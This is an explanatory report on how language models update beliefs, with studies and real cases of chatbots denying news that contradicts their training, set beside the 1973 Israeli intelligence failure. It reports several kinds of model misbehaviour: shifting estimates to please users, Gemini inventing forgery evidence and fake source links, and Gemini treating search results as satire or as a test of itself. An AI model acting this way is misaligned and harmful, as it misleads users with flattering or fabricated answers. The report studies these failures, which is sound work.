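Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in chemistry and biology tasks. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, they asked five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search for the best option in seven data sets. In one task, the models looked for the combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature that gives the best chemical reaction. The models proposed experiments in small batches, and the researchers returned results from published measurements.

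The researchers had a separate language model read the reasoning traces and estimate how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination. They also inferred these beliefs from the experiments the tested model chose. The two estimates agreed well.

The test for over-reaction relies on the fact that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision. If she expected to raise her estimate tomorrow, she would raise it today. Her high estimates should therefore neither rise nor fall on average. If they tend to fall and her low ones tend to rise, she has been over-reacting to each new result. If her high estimates tend to rise further, she is becoming entrenched in her first view.

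Akke and colleagues found that all five models over-reacted to results and showed no entrenchment. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels and when they disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals, so prior knowledge of chemistry was not the cause.

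Measurement noise can look like over-reaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower the next time. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found over-reaction. Noise biases the slope that Imran and colleagues used towards under-updating, so without corrections the two methods could show opposite errors in the same model even if it updates correctly.

The models also chose experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. When the researchers removed the list and let the models use the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely. The recent data in the prompt seem to have influenced their choices too much. But the chemistry never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have noticed a change.

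### Estimates that follow the user's wishes

A model can also change its conclusion with no new evidence. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models simulated price data from 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. By design, the mergers raised prices in three of six departments, for an average effect of about 4.2% by the end of the period. A neutral prompt asked the model to determine the effect, another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third asked for the reverse. The researchers collected 2,160 responses, half of them on a copy of the data relabelled as retail sales.

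The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most when the user wanted to see no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. The user's wish should not have moved the estimates, because a user is about as likely to have that wish whether or not mergers raise prices, which in Bayesian terms means a likelihood ratio of about 1.

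One objection is that the prompt told the model to show a particular result, so the model may have shifted its answer to follow instructions, without changing its belief. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could adjust its presentation and still report the same numbers. Either way, the user receives a different number. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models are more prone to this shift because they can analyse the data in more defensible ways and pick one that suits the user.

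Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented 18 models with false claims about plain facts, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. Larger and chat-trained models were less easily persuaded than smaller and base models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were more persuasive than tentative claims or reports of what someone's brother believes.

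Resistance was the right response, since every claim was false. But a user who truthfully reports that a president has lost power also contradicts what a model trained before the event will have learned. The experiment included no true claims of this kind, so it can't show whether the larger models were better at judging claims or just less likely to change their answers.

### Conditions that favour each error

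The strength of the evidence probably matters most. Akke and colleagues cite earlier experiments with drawn cards, in which people over-reacted to weak signals and under-reacted to strong ones, and language models also over-reacted when the signal was weak. The later results mostly fit this pattern. Models over-reacted to a handful of noisy laboratory measurements, which are weak evidence, and most under-reacted to a market price close to one dollar, which is strong evidence. If the pattern carries over to advice, an advisor would react too much to a single opinion poll and too little to an official announcement that a policy has ended.

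The strength of the older belief also matters. In the chemistry tasks, the models had only vague expectations from training about which ingredients would work, and the data in the prompt quickly displaced them. Models have learned the capital of France from countless texts, and a user's contrary claim had much less effect on the larger models. Akke and colleagues also note that earlier studies found entrenchment mainly where models knew a subject well and kept reasoning without new data, a pattern close to confirmation bias.

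Beliefs formed during a session may behave differently from beliefs formed in training. The chemistry models shifted most after the first results. In the games, updates shrank over the rounds, and in the hidden-rule tasks many models kept the rule they had worked out earlier. A model might therefore over-react to the first evidence it sees and then keep the resulting view despite later evidence. No single experiment has followed one model through both stages, and one result counts against a simple version of this idea. When Wang and colleagues left old cases visible in the prompt, six of seven models improved and Qwen3.8-27B got worse, although some of those cases came from before the rule changed.

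A user's wishes could make any of these errors worse. Someone who asks an advisor for arguments that a sanctions regime still applies may get an estimate biased toward that conclusion, even if the advisor has found a report that the sanctions have ended.

Several conditions for under-updating would be present if a model received news that a head of state had been captured. The model has learned the old fact thoroughly, the news is strong evidence, and it may come as a bare statement from a user. These experiments suggest that the model would give the news too little weight, but none of them tested a large, current model on a real change of this kind.

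## What chatbots did when news contradicted their training

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, a journalist asked chatbots about it. This happened to provide the test missing from the experiments, of how large commercial models respond when a fact they have learned thoroughly suddenly changes in the real world.

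### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT told Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine WIRED, "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Its possible explanations for his confusion included sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Accurate reports were already online, but Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises real-time web content, answered that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. It added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

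Marcus, a critic of language models whom Barrett consulted, writes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, but he does not describe their answers. A chatbot could have avoided the mistake by searching, or by saying that it could not know about that morning's events.

Some doubt was reasonable, because people often ask chatbots about false rumours, and a question alone is weak evidence that something has happened. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), also found that many of the images on social media were fake, although the White House had confirmed the operation itself. But doubt did not justify a flat denial, since the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024 and therefore no stored knowledge of January 2026. Perplexity's answer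 is odder because it included a date, and Maduro could have been president in late 2025 and still have been a prisoner on 3 January.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, concluding that the fault lay in the decision whether to search the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that Tow Center staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and that this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times.

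Chatbots do not search the web for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automatic routing system decides when to search based on the prompt and its context, and companies do not disclose how it works. Jesse Dwyer, a spokesman for Perplexity, told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent fewer resources on the question and may have relied on old information. The reason for the flag is unknown, but if the system flagged the question because the claim seemed improbable, it would check surprising news less thoroughly than other news.

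The Tow Center's repeat test is good evidence that the cutoff was not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence about what changed. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after Barrett's test and supposed that OpenAI had already patched the problem. News coverage was also growing by the hour. In a test published on 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions and found that most of the chatbots were accurate by then. Erratic routing, a patch or better search results could each have produced this sequence. Asking the question many times from several accounts on the first morning might have shown which was responsible.

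A failure to search also does not explain the wording of the denials, because a model that has not searched can still tell the user that its information ends in 2024. Developers differ in what they tell their models about training cutoffs. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare the two sets of standing instructions that are public. Anthropic tells Claude that it often cannot know whether a reported event after its cutoff took place, and that it should say so. xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Suzgun and colleagues warn that the two products differ in too many other ways to attribute their behaviour to these instructions.

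### Gemini 3 and the date

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, according to an account carried by BusinessGhana, and when Karpathy told it the date, it accused him of tricking it. As proof, he gave it press reports, images and Google search results. It called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini looked up the headlines, found that they were true and apologised, writing that its "internal clock was wrong".

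Gemini saw the same headlines first from Karpathy and then through its search tool. It makes some sense to trust the search tool more, since a user can forge a screenshot more easily than live search results. Without the tool, Gemini had no way to check what Karpathy showed it.

The model's starting assumption was still poor. Models stay in use long after their training data end, so a model that has not been told the date should assume it is later than the newest data. For a model trained on data through 2024, 2025 was already more likely than 2024 before Karpathy showed it anything.

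The "dead giveaways" Gemini cited are more worrying than its doubt. If the images were genuine, they contained no signs of forgery, so Gemini had produced specific evidence for a wrong conclusion. Karpathy could reject it because he knew the date. Someone who asks an advisor whether a leaked document or war photograph is authentic doesn't already know the answer, and a list of details makes a wrong one more persuasive.

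### Search results treated as fiction

Access to search did not always correct a chatbot's outdated assumptions. In February 2026, a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro published extracts from its reasoning traces on questions about current events. The model had search results in these cases but often treated them as something other than news.

Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning trace showed that it doubted the search results. They carried dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which Gemini described as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculative in its trace. Asked about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, it concluded that the results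 were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. It took the date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, a chatbot produced a reasoning trace that listed three possible explanations for the question: a faulty system clock, a fictional setting or a request for predictions. The trace ended with a plan to write a forecast in the form of current news.

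This is an almost pure case of explaining away. No new report counted against the theory, because a good simulation would also contain consistent reports and a plausible date. A later section describes this error formally.

The user noted that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, but used extra time and computation to get there. For a simple lookup, it makes little difference whether a model treats a document as true or as part of a fictional scenario, because the document contains the answer either way. The difference matters more for advice, because a model asked how a firm should prepare for new tariffs has to fill in much that no document states. If it treats the documents as fiction, it may fill those gaps with outdated assumptions from its training. Zheng and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their models could usually repeat new facts but often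 could not reason from them. The published traces did not include a question of this kind.

Reasoning traces are also imperfect evidence. Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's written reasoning can differ from the actual basis of its answer, so Gemini may write about simulations more often than it acts on the idea.

### Where the process broke down

ChatGPT most likely denied the news on 3 January because it had not searched. The same is probably true of Perplexity, if Dwyer's explanation is right. In the February traces, the model had searched but did not believe what it found, so better routing would not have helped.

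The clearest examples of chatbots not knowing the date are complaints on Google's developer forum. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the consumer app but placed the present in May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A reply attributes the difference to the tools that the app supplies, such as search. Another user showed the model a picture from his security camera and got the reply that the year was wrong. He played along, and the model's replies eventually treated his messages as information from the future. Gemini apparently adopted this explanation more readily than the possibility that a year had passed, although the user had been steering it that way.

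A chatbot's mistake about the date can lead it to invent sources. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting his website with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add links supporting what he had written about a war, but the links were invented. When he asked why, the model replied that it had taken 2026 to be in the future, which would have given it no reason to look for real reports. The consumer version of Gemini gave him several current links for the same material.

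Karpathy's case combines two of these faults, because Gemini started with the wrong year and then dismissed good evidence of the right one. The search was missing because of Karpathy's oversight, not a routing error like ChatGPT's.

These cases show that widely used products can behave this way, and the traces give some idea of how, but we can't tell from them how often it happens. People post conversations that are funny or alarming, and rarely the many in which a chatbot looked up the news and reported it. The cases are also hard to repeat, since companies change their services without notice and users seldom record the settings. Karpathy came closest to an experiment when he changed one setting and saw the answer change. But the search tool gave Gemini both more evidence and a more trustworthy source, and his account does not show which mattered.

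### Audits of news answers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which built on an earlier BBC study, reports a test in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists judged 2,709 answers and found significant accuracy problems in 20%. The rate for each product was between 18% and 22%.

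The report lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate rate, so the share of seriously outdated answers is below that 20%. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope when asked by at least one broadcaster. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO.

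Not all of these errors came from stored knowledge. Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Its answer matched the article it found, but the article was almost 20 years old. In another case, Gemini described Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that contained the correct information.

The audit also recorded a denial much like those of January 2026. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer. Similar answers to two broadcasters, in different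 languages, are better evidence than a single viral post.

Chatbots also refused a smaller share of questions, 0.5% in this audit compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier one. A chatbot that rarely refuses will usually answer even when its information is out of date.

The judges had an interest in the result because broadcasters are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. The prompts also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led some chatbots to use poorer sources.

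Suzgun and colleagues ran a more controlled audit from 9 to 22 February 2026, the same weeks the Gemini traces appeared. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages and asked six chatbots to answer them with search turned on. Every question stated the date. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. Three language models sorted these errors by cause.

| Cause of error | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
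|---|---|---|
| Found no adequate source | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Confused times or gave outdated information | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The remaining errors had other causes, such as misreading a source or formatting an answer badly. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Suzgun and colleagues also think the figure in the last row is too low, because confusion about time often occurs in the errors they attributed to a different source.

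Overriding the evidence accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, against 6% to 10% for the other models, but Gemini 3 Pro made so few errors that this was about 1.3% of its answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was wrong so often that it must have overridden evidence in at least 1.8% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the questions correctly in the same month that it described the news as satire in its traces, which fits the user's impression that its doubts seldom affected its answers.

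The audit probably missed some disbelief, however. All five options usually assumed the event had happened, so a chatbot that would have said "that didn't happen" still had to pick one. The questions also asked for details such as the host city of a round of peace talks, and a model is unlikely to have stored an older answer to those. A question like "Who is the Pope?" tests much more directly whether a model relies on old knowledge or new. And because the researchers supplied the date and turned search on, they ruled out two of the three faults in advance.

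The researchers also tested for the opposite error, accepting false claims, by asking each model 100 questions containing subtle falsehoods. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father who had died. GPT-5 gave a name without correcting the mistake. It accepted the false premise in 64% of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting them, did so in 20%. Within two months, OpenAI's products had denied a real event and accepted false ones. Making a chatbot accept users' claims more readily would reduce the first error but increase the second.

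All the models in these two audits date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has published a more recent audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of benchmark reports. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the audit tested five leading models over ten weeks, and they persistently failed on civic facts that change over time.

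## The 1973 Israeli failure and the inquiry into it

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of fasting, when most of the country stops work. In the preceding days, Israel's Military Intelligence had explained why it expected no attack. The war killed 2,656 Israelis, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. About six weeks after it began, the government set up a commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. The commission could question officers and check their answers against dated documents, which nobody has yet been able to do when a chatbot denies the news.

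### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974) found that Military Intelligence had relied on two assumptions:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

The first assumption came largely from Egypt's own leaders. In June 1967 Israeli pilots destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a single morning, and Egypt lost the Sinai Peninsula within days. Its commanders did not want to face that again. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Anwar Sadat, was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and gave it documents about Sadat's requests to Moscow for advanced weapons. Israeli analysts thought Egypt was waiting for long-range fighters and Scud missiles (Wilson Quarterly,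 2014).

The second assumption was based on a comparison of forces. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an estimate in which Military Intelligence judged that the Syrians did not believe they could succeed alone on the Golan Heights, mainly because they were weak in the air.

This view was reasonable in 1971. It had good sources, and it proved correct when Sadat declared 1971 a year of decision and the year passed without a war. Under the conception, Military Intelligence thought war was unlikely before 1975, when it expected Egyptian and Syrian air power to improve, as Vanetik and Shalom recount in a Hebrew article on the American side of the failure. Commission documents described in The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* show that just before the attack the army still assumed that war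 was unlikely for two years.

### Egypt's new war aim

In October 1972 Sadat told his senior commanders that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. The war minister objected, and Sadat replaced him. The army had thought of war as a campaign to retake Sinai, which meant crossing open desert under Israeli air attack. It now planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank, and leave the great powers to force a negotiation. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could cover that strip from the near bank, so the plan didn't require bombers that could reach Israeli airfields.

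Sadat chose the smaller aim because he took Israel's superiority seriously, according to an analysis in World Israel News. Much of the intelligence behind the conception was therefore still true in 1973. Egypt still lacked the long-range aircraft, and its generals still feared Israel's aircraft. But weakness in the air no longer meant that Egypt would hold back from war, and an analyst who went on counting its long-range aircraft would have kept finding the conception confirmed. The commission described the conception as having "in practice become obsolete", which is close to the definition of a stale prior.

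### The warnings of September and October

The first signs came from Syria. Israeli pilots shot down several Syrian aircraft in mid-September, and over the next weeks the Syrian army massed opposite the Golan Heights. It eventually sent 1,400 tanks into the battle there, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* recounts that Israeli Military Intelligence believed the Syrians were making a show of force after the air battle. Military Intelligence also classed the deployment as defensive.

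On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan came secretly to Israel to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir. He took a considerable risk, since Jordan was officially at war with Israel, so his warning deserved some weight. But his detailed information concerned the Syrian army, and Military Intelligence did not think Syria would fight without Egypt. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, accepted that there was no danger of war. He eventually agreed to a high alert, but Israel called up no reservists.

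Egypt began a large exercise along the canal on 1 October, and Military Intelligence believed it was only an exercise. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, later told the commission, in testimony published by Ynet, that the intelligence officers had been certain because Egypt had held such exercises before and they knew what one looked like. But the commission found that the deployment was unprecedented in its size and in the way the forces faced the front. Comparing it with past exercises should have made the officers less confident.

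Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, on the Suez Canal front, wrote memoranda on 1 and 3 October arguing that the Egyptian exercise could be cover for a real attack. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not pass them on because headquarters had already decided that the activity was an exercise. The senior analysts therefore never had to answer Siman-Tov's arguments. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

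On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could not explain. Military Intelligence considered that Moscow might know of an Arab plan, but also that it might have quarrelled with its allies or feared an Israeli attack. A quarrel was conceivable because Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers the year before.

On Friday 5 October, Military Intelligence sent out a review listing many signs of preparation for war on both fronts. It concluded that an attack remained improbable because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. By then, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who read the review did not know this. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, told the General Staff that day that the chance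 of war was "lower than low".

At 4:45 that afternoon, a four-sentence message reported the departure of the Soviet families from Syria and indicated that a joint attack was imminent. Zeira and the commission later clashed over this message.

Marwan's last message ended the argument, and Military Intelligence no longer had an innocent explanation. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, had flown to London to meet him, and at 3:50 on Saturday morning Meir's military secretary woke her with the news that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. The high command now expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came four hours earlier, which disrupted the call-up of reserves and the deployment along the canal.

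Most of these explanations were plausible individually. But for all of them to be true, Syria had to be nervous, Egypt training and Moscow quarrelling with both in the same week and for unrelated reasons, whereas a joint attack explained all of the evidence.

The second assumption, that Syria would not attack alone, made matters worse. Elazar testified that he had repeated it "over and over". Once analysts had classed the Egyptian activity as an exercise, even extensive evidence from the Golan Heights could hardly change their estimate. Their mistake about Egypt therefore led them to discount the warnings on both fronts.

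### Deception and the alert of spring 1973

Egypt and Syria worked hard to encourage these explanations. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports figures that Shmuel Gonen, the general in charge of the southern front, gave the commission. Based on prisoners' accounts, at least 93% of the Egyptian officers had not known of the attack two days beforehand. An Israeli agent in an ordinary Egyptian unit could therefore have honestly reported that the unit was on exercise.

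Egypt and Syria also deceived Israel more actively, according to a study of the failure by Avi Shlaim, a historian of the Arab–Israeli conflict. They welcomed an American peace initiative in September and planted newspaper items in Lebanon about neglected Soviet equipment near the canal. The Syrians dug their tanks in, as an army does when it expects an attack. Shlaim also counts the kidnapping of Soviet Jews by Palestinian gunmen in Austria as a decoy.

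The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes an agency report from mid-September 1973 that called the Syrian movements preparations for war disguised as training. The deception still succeeded, largely because it supported what Israeli and American analysts already believed.

Their experience that spring had also made them more sceptical. In April and May 1973 Israel received warnings, some of them from Marwan, that Egypt would soon attack. Zeira thought this unlikely, but Elazar took the warnings more seriously and put the army through months of expensive preparations. When no war came, Zeira's standing rose, and it became harder to recommend another costly alert on similar evidence.

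Zeira's correct prediction in May deserved less influence than it had, because it was weak evidence that his reasoning was sound. A forecaster who predicted peace every week would have been right for more than three years after the ceasefire of August 1970, whether or not he understood Egypt. The outcome in May was also evidence only of Sadat's plans in the spring, which could change by the autumn.

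### Listening devices that were off

Zeira had promised the army that he could give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up of reserves. He had some reason for confidence, because Israel had secret equipment in Egypt that was probably for listening to communications. Officials called it the "special means of collection". According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the service used it only intermittently from June 1973, for fear that the Egyptians would find it, and only Zeira could order its use.

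Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, asked repeatedly during the week before the war for permission to switch the devices on. Zeira refused, according to Digli's testimony in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Digli told the commission only that the situation was unusual and that Israel should make full use of its equipment, not that he had foreseen the war.

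Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, argues that a misunderstanding about these devices is the missing explanation for why Israel failed to mobilise despite having so much information. If Dayan and Elazar thought the devices were on, they could reasonably take the silence as strong evidence against war, but silence from devices that were off was not evidence of anything. Historians disagree about how the misunderstanding arose. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, re-examines whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and how likely the devices were to have given a warning.

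People who asked ChatGPT about Venezuela on 3 January 2026 ran a similar risk. A user who assumed that it had searched the web would have taken its denial to mean that no reports existed.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission published its interim report at the start of April 1974. It gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: stubborn adherence to the conception, Zeira's unfounded promise of a warning, and a habit of reading the warnings that arrived as signs of an exercise and a defensive deployment. It also criticised Zeira for not using other means of collecting intelligence. He was sure of his estimate, so he had little reason to look for evidence against it.

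The commission called for the removal of Zeira and three other intelligence officers: his deputy Aryeh Shalev, the Egypt specialist Yona Bandman, and Gedalia, who had held back Siman-Tov's memoranda. Shalev had testified that he was flexible about the conception and willing to reassess it from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with his department's documents and found that his evaluations had never departed from the conception.

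Elazar also lost his post. The commission thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even though Egypt's intentions were still unclear. This criticism would hold even if the estimate had been right, because the enemy forces were in place and on full alert, and a small probability of attack can justify precautions when the damage would be very large. The army also had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone, because it relied on Zeira's promise.

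Dayan and Meir escaped blame. The commission held that a reasonable defence minister did not have to order more than his generals advised, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. According to Al-Monitor (2013), Yitzhak Rabin, who was labour minister when the commission first reported, told an interviewer in 1980 that he had refused to accept a report that blamed the military alone. The commission's evidence on the politicians was incomplete because it never received diaries kept in the prime minister's bureau, which the Israel State Archives have since released.

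Its institutional proposals were aimed mainly at the monopoly of Military Intelligence, which had been the only body in the country to produce estimates. The commission wanted:

- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, with a small staff able to make its own estimates
- a stronger, independent research department in the Foreign Ministry
- an evaluation unit inside the Mossad
- clear rules for sending raw reports to the various research bodies and to ministers
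- a Military Intelligence that concentrated on military questions and passed on its analysts' disagreements

The last proposal addressed a serious problem on 5 October, when readers of the review could not see that most of the specialists disagreed with its conclusion.

### The American post-mortem

American analysts made the same error for partly different reasons. In late 1973 the staff that coordinated the US intelligence agencies reviewed everything those agencies had published on the subject since May, along with thousands of raw reports. *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977) describes the results. Shryock had much of the responsibility for the programme and wrote partly from memory.

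The review found a great deal of information pointing to war, and no official warning based on it. According to Shryock, the analysts had reasoned in four steps:

1. An Arab attack could end only in a disastrous Arab defeat.
2. Any rational leader could see this.
3. Sadat and President Assad of Syria were rational.
4. They would therefore not attack.

The argument also depends on the premise that a rational leader goes to war only to win on the battlefield. Sadat expected to gain politically from a limited war even if his army did not win it. In a paper published on the day the war began, analysts still wrote that for the Syrian president "a military adventure now would be suicidal".

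In May 1973 the CIA had already estimated that if Egypt started a war, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". On 31 May the State Department's intelligence bureau went further. In a memorandum released by the National Security Archive (2013), it called it a "better than even bet" that Egypt would go to war by autumn to bring the great powers into the dispute. The post-mortem called this a "case of wisdom lost", and its investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for why analysts forgot the assessment over the summer.

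According to Shryock, earlier false alarms had made American analysts less responsive to new warnings, and the long run of Arab defeats had made them sure of Israel's superiority. The Israelis' calm also reassured them more than it should have, because Israeli and American analysts were reading many of the same signs with similar assumptions. Their agreement therefore added much less than a second independent opinion would have.

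Organisational barriers blocked one late warning. An intern at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, concluded in September that war was imminent, and some of her colleagues gradually agreed. But the NSA had no authority to publish finished assessments. The Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* recounts that the CIA was sceptical when the intern briefed it on 4 October.

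Most of the post-mortem's recommendations concerned communication and workload, such as a single situation report in a crisis instead of four. Shryock notes that only one recommendation dealt directly with preconceptions. It called for a systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

### Competing explanations

INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, notes that later studies of the 1973 failure found that analysts had misinterpreted reliable warnings. The case does not fit well with an older theory of surprise from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which attributed the American failure there to a lack of concrete warnings and the difficulty of telling signals from noise.

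Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, also starts from the fact that Israel had ample and accurate information. He borrows a distinction from the political economist Klaus Knorr. In a technical surprise, the enemy hides a weapon or a move that would have been consistent with expectations. In a behavioural surprise, the enemy does something that expectations ruled out, because he is irrational, because the expectations were never realistic, or because they were once realistic but are now out of date. Shlaim classes 1973 as a behavioural surprise caused by outdated expectations.

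He gives a largely institutional explanation for why nobody updated the expectations. One service produced all the estimates, and no rival had the staff or standing to challenge them. He also thinks the political leadership dominated the intelligence service too much. The American experience suggests that monopoly is not a complete explanation, since Washington had several agencies and at least one strong written dissent. But it is an imperfect test because those agencies deferred to Israel's judgement.

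Shlaim proposes, among other safeguards, that analysts state their assumptions explicitly so that they notice when new evidence contradicts them. This would have helped less than it seems, because "Egypt will not attack without long-range aircraft" is explicit and easy to check, and analysts kept finding that Egypt lacked the aircraft. They also needed to write down why the aircraft mattered, which was that Egypt meant to retake all of Sinai, so that they could ask whether it still did. Shlaim's advice to keep revising assumptions from the other side's point of view comes closer to prompting that question.

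In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski looked instead at individuals. They argued that Zeira and Bandman had an unusually strong need for closure, meaning that they wanted definite answers and disliked ambiguity. People with this need tend to settle on a view early and resist reopening it. Their argument is consistent with the commission's description of Zeira as a very able officer who made unqualified decisions and was ready to act as the final arbiter of intelligence in Israel.

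Most of the senior specialists expected war by 5 October, which supports this explanation, because if the whole service had held the conception, they should have held it too. But it is risky to judge a man's character from his behaviour in a known disaster, and the same firmness looked like good judgement in May. American analysts, who did not work for Zeira, also predicted peace, so his character cannot be the whole explanation. It may better explain why he withheld the doubts of others and kept the devices off.

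Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, doubts that any reorganisation can prevent such failures, because evidence before an attack is ambiguous and institutions let their reforms decay. He attributes major failures of warning more to the psychology of leaders than to analysts missing the relevant data. He finds the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocacy and changes in incentives, either too demanding of leaders' time or likely to create new problems. Under worst-case analysis, Israel would have mobilised after many of Sadat's threats, and each false alarm would have made the next warning less persuasive. Israel was caught by surprise again in October 2023, despite half a century of reforms.

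Betts's argument doesn't show that this particular failure was inevitable. Zeira could have switched on the listening devices or told ministers that his specialists disagreed with him, and neither step required a new institution or a mobilisation. The argument is stronger against the hope of eliminating surprise than against simple measures like these.

He also points out that a successful warning can look like a false one if it leads a country to mobilise and the enemy then calls off the attack. The alert of spring 1973 may have been such a case. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat meant to attack in May, so it is unclear whether the alert from which Israeli officers drew their lesson was a false alarm.

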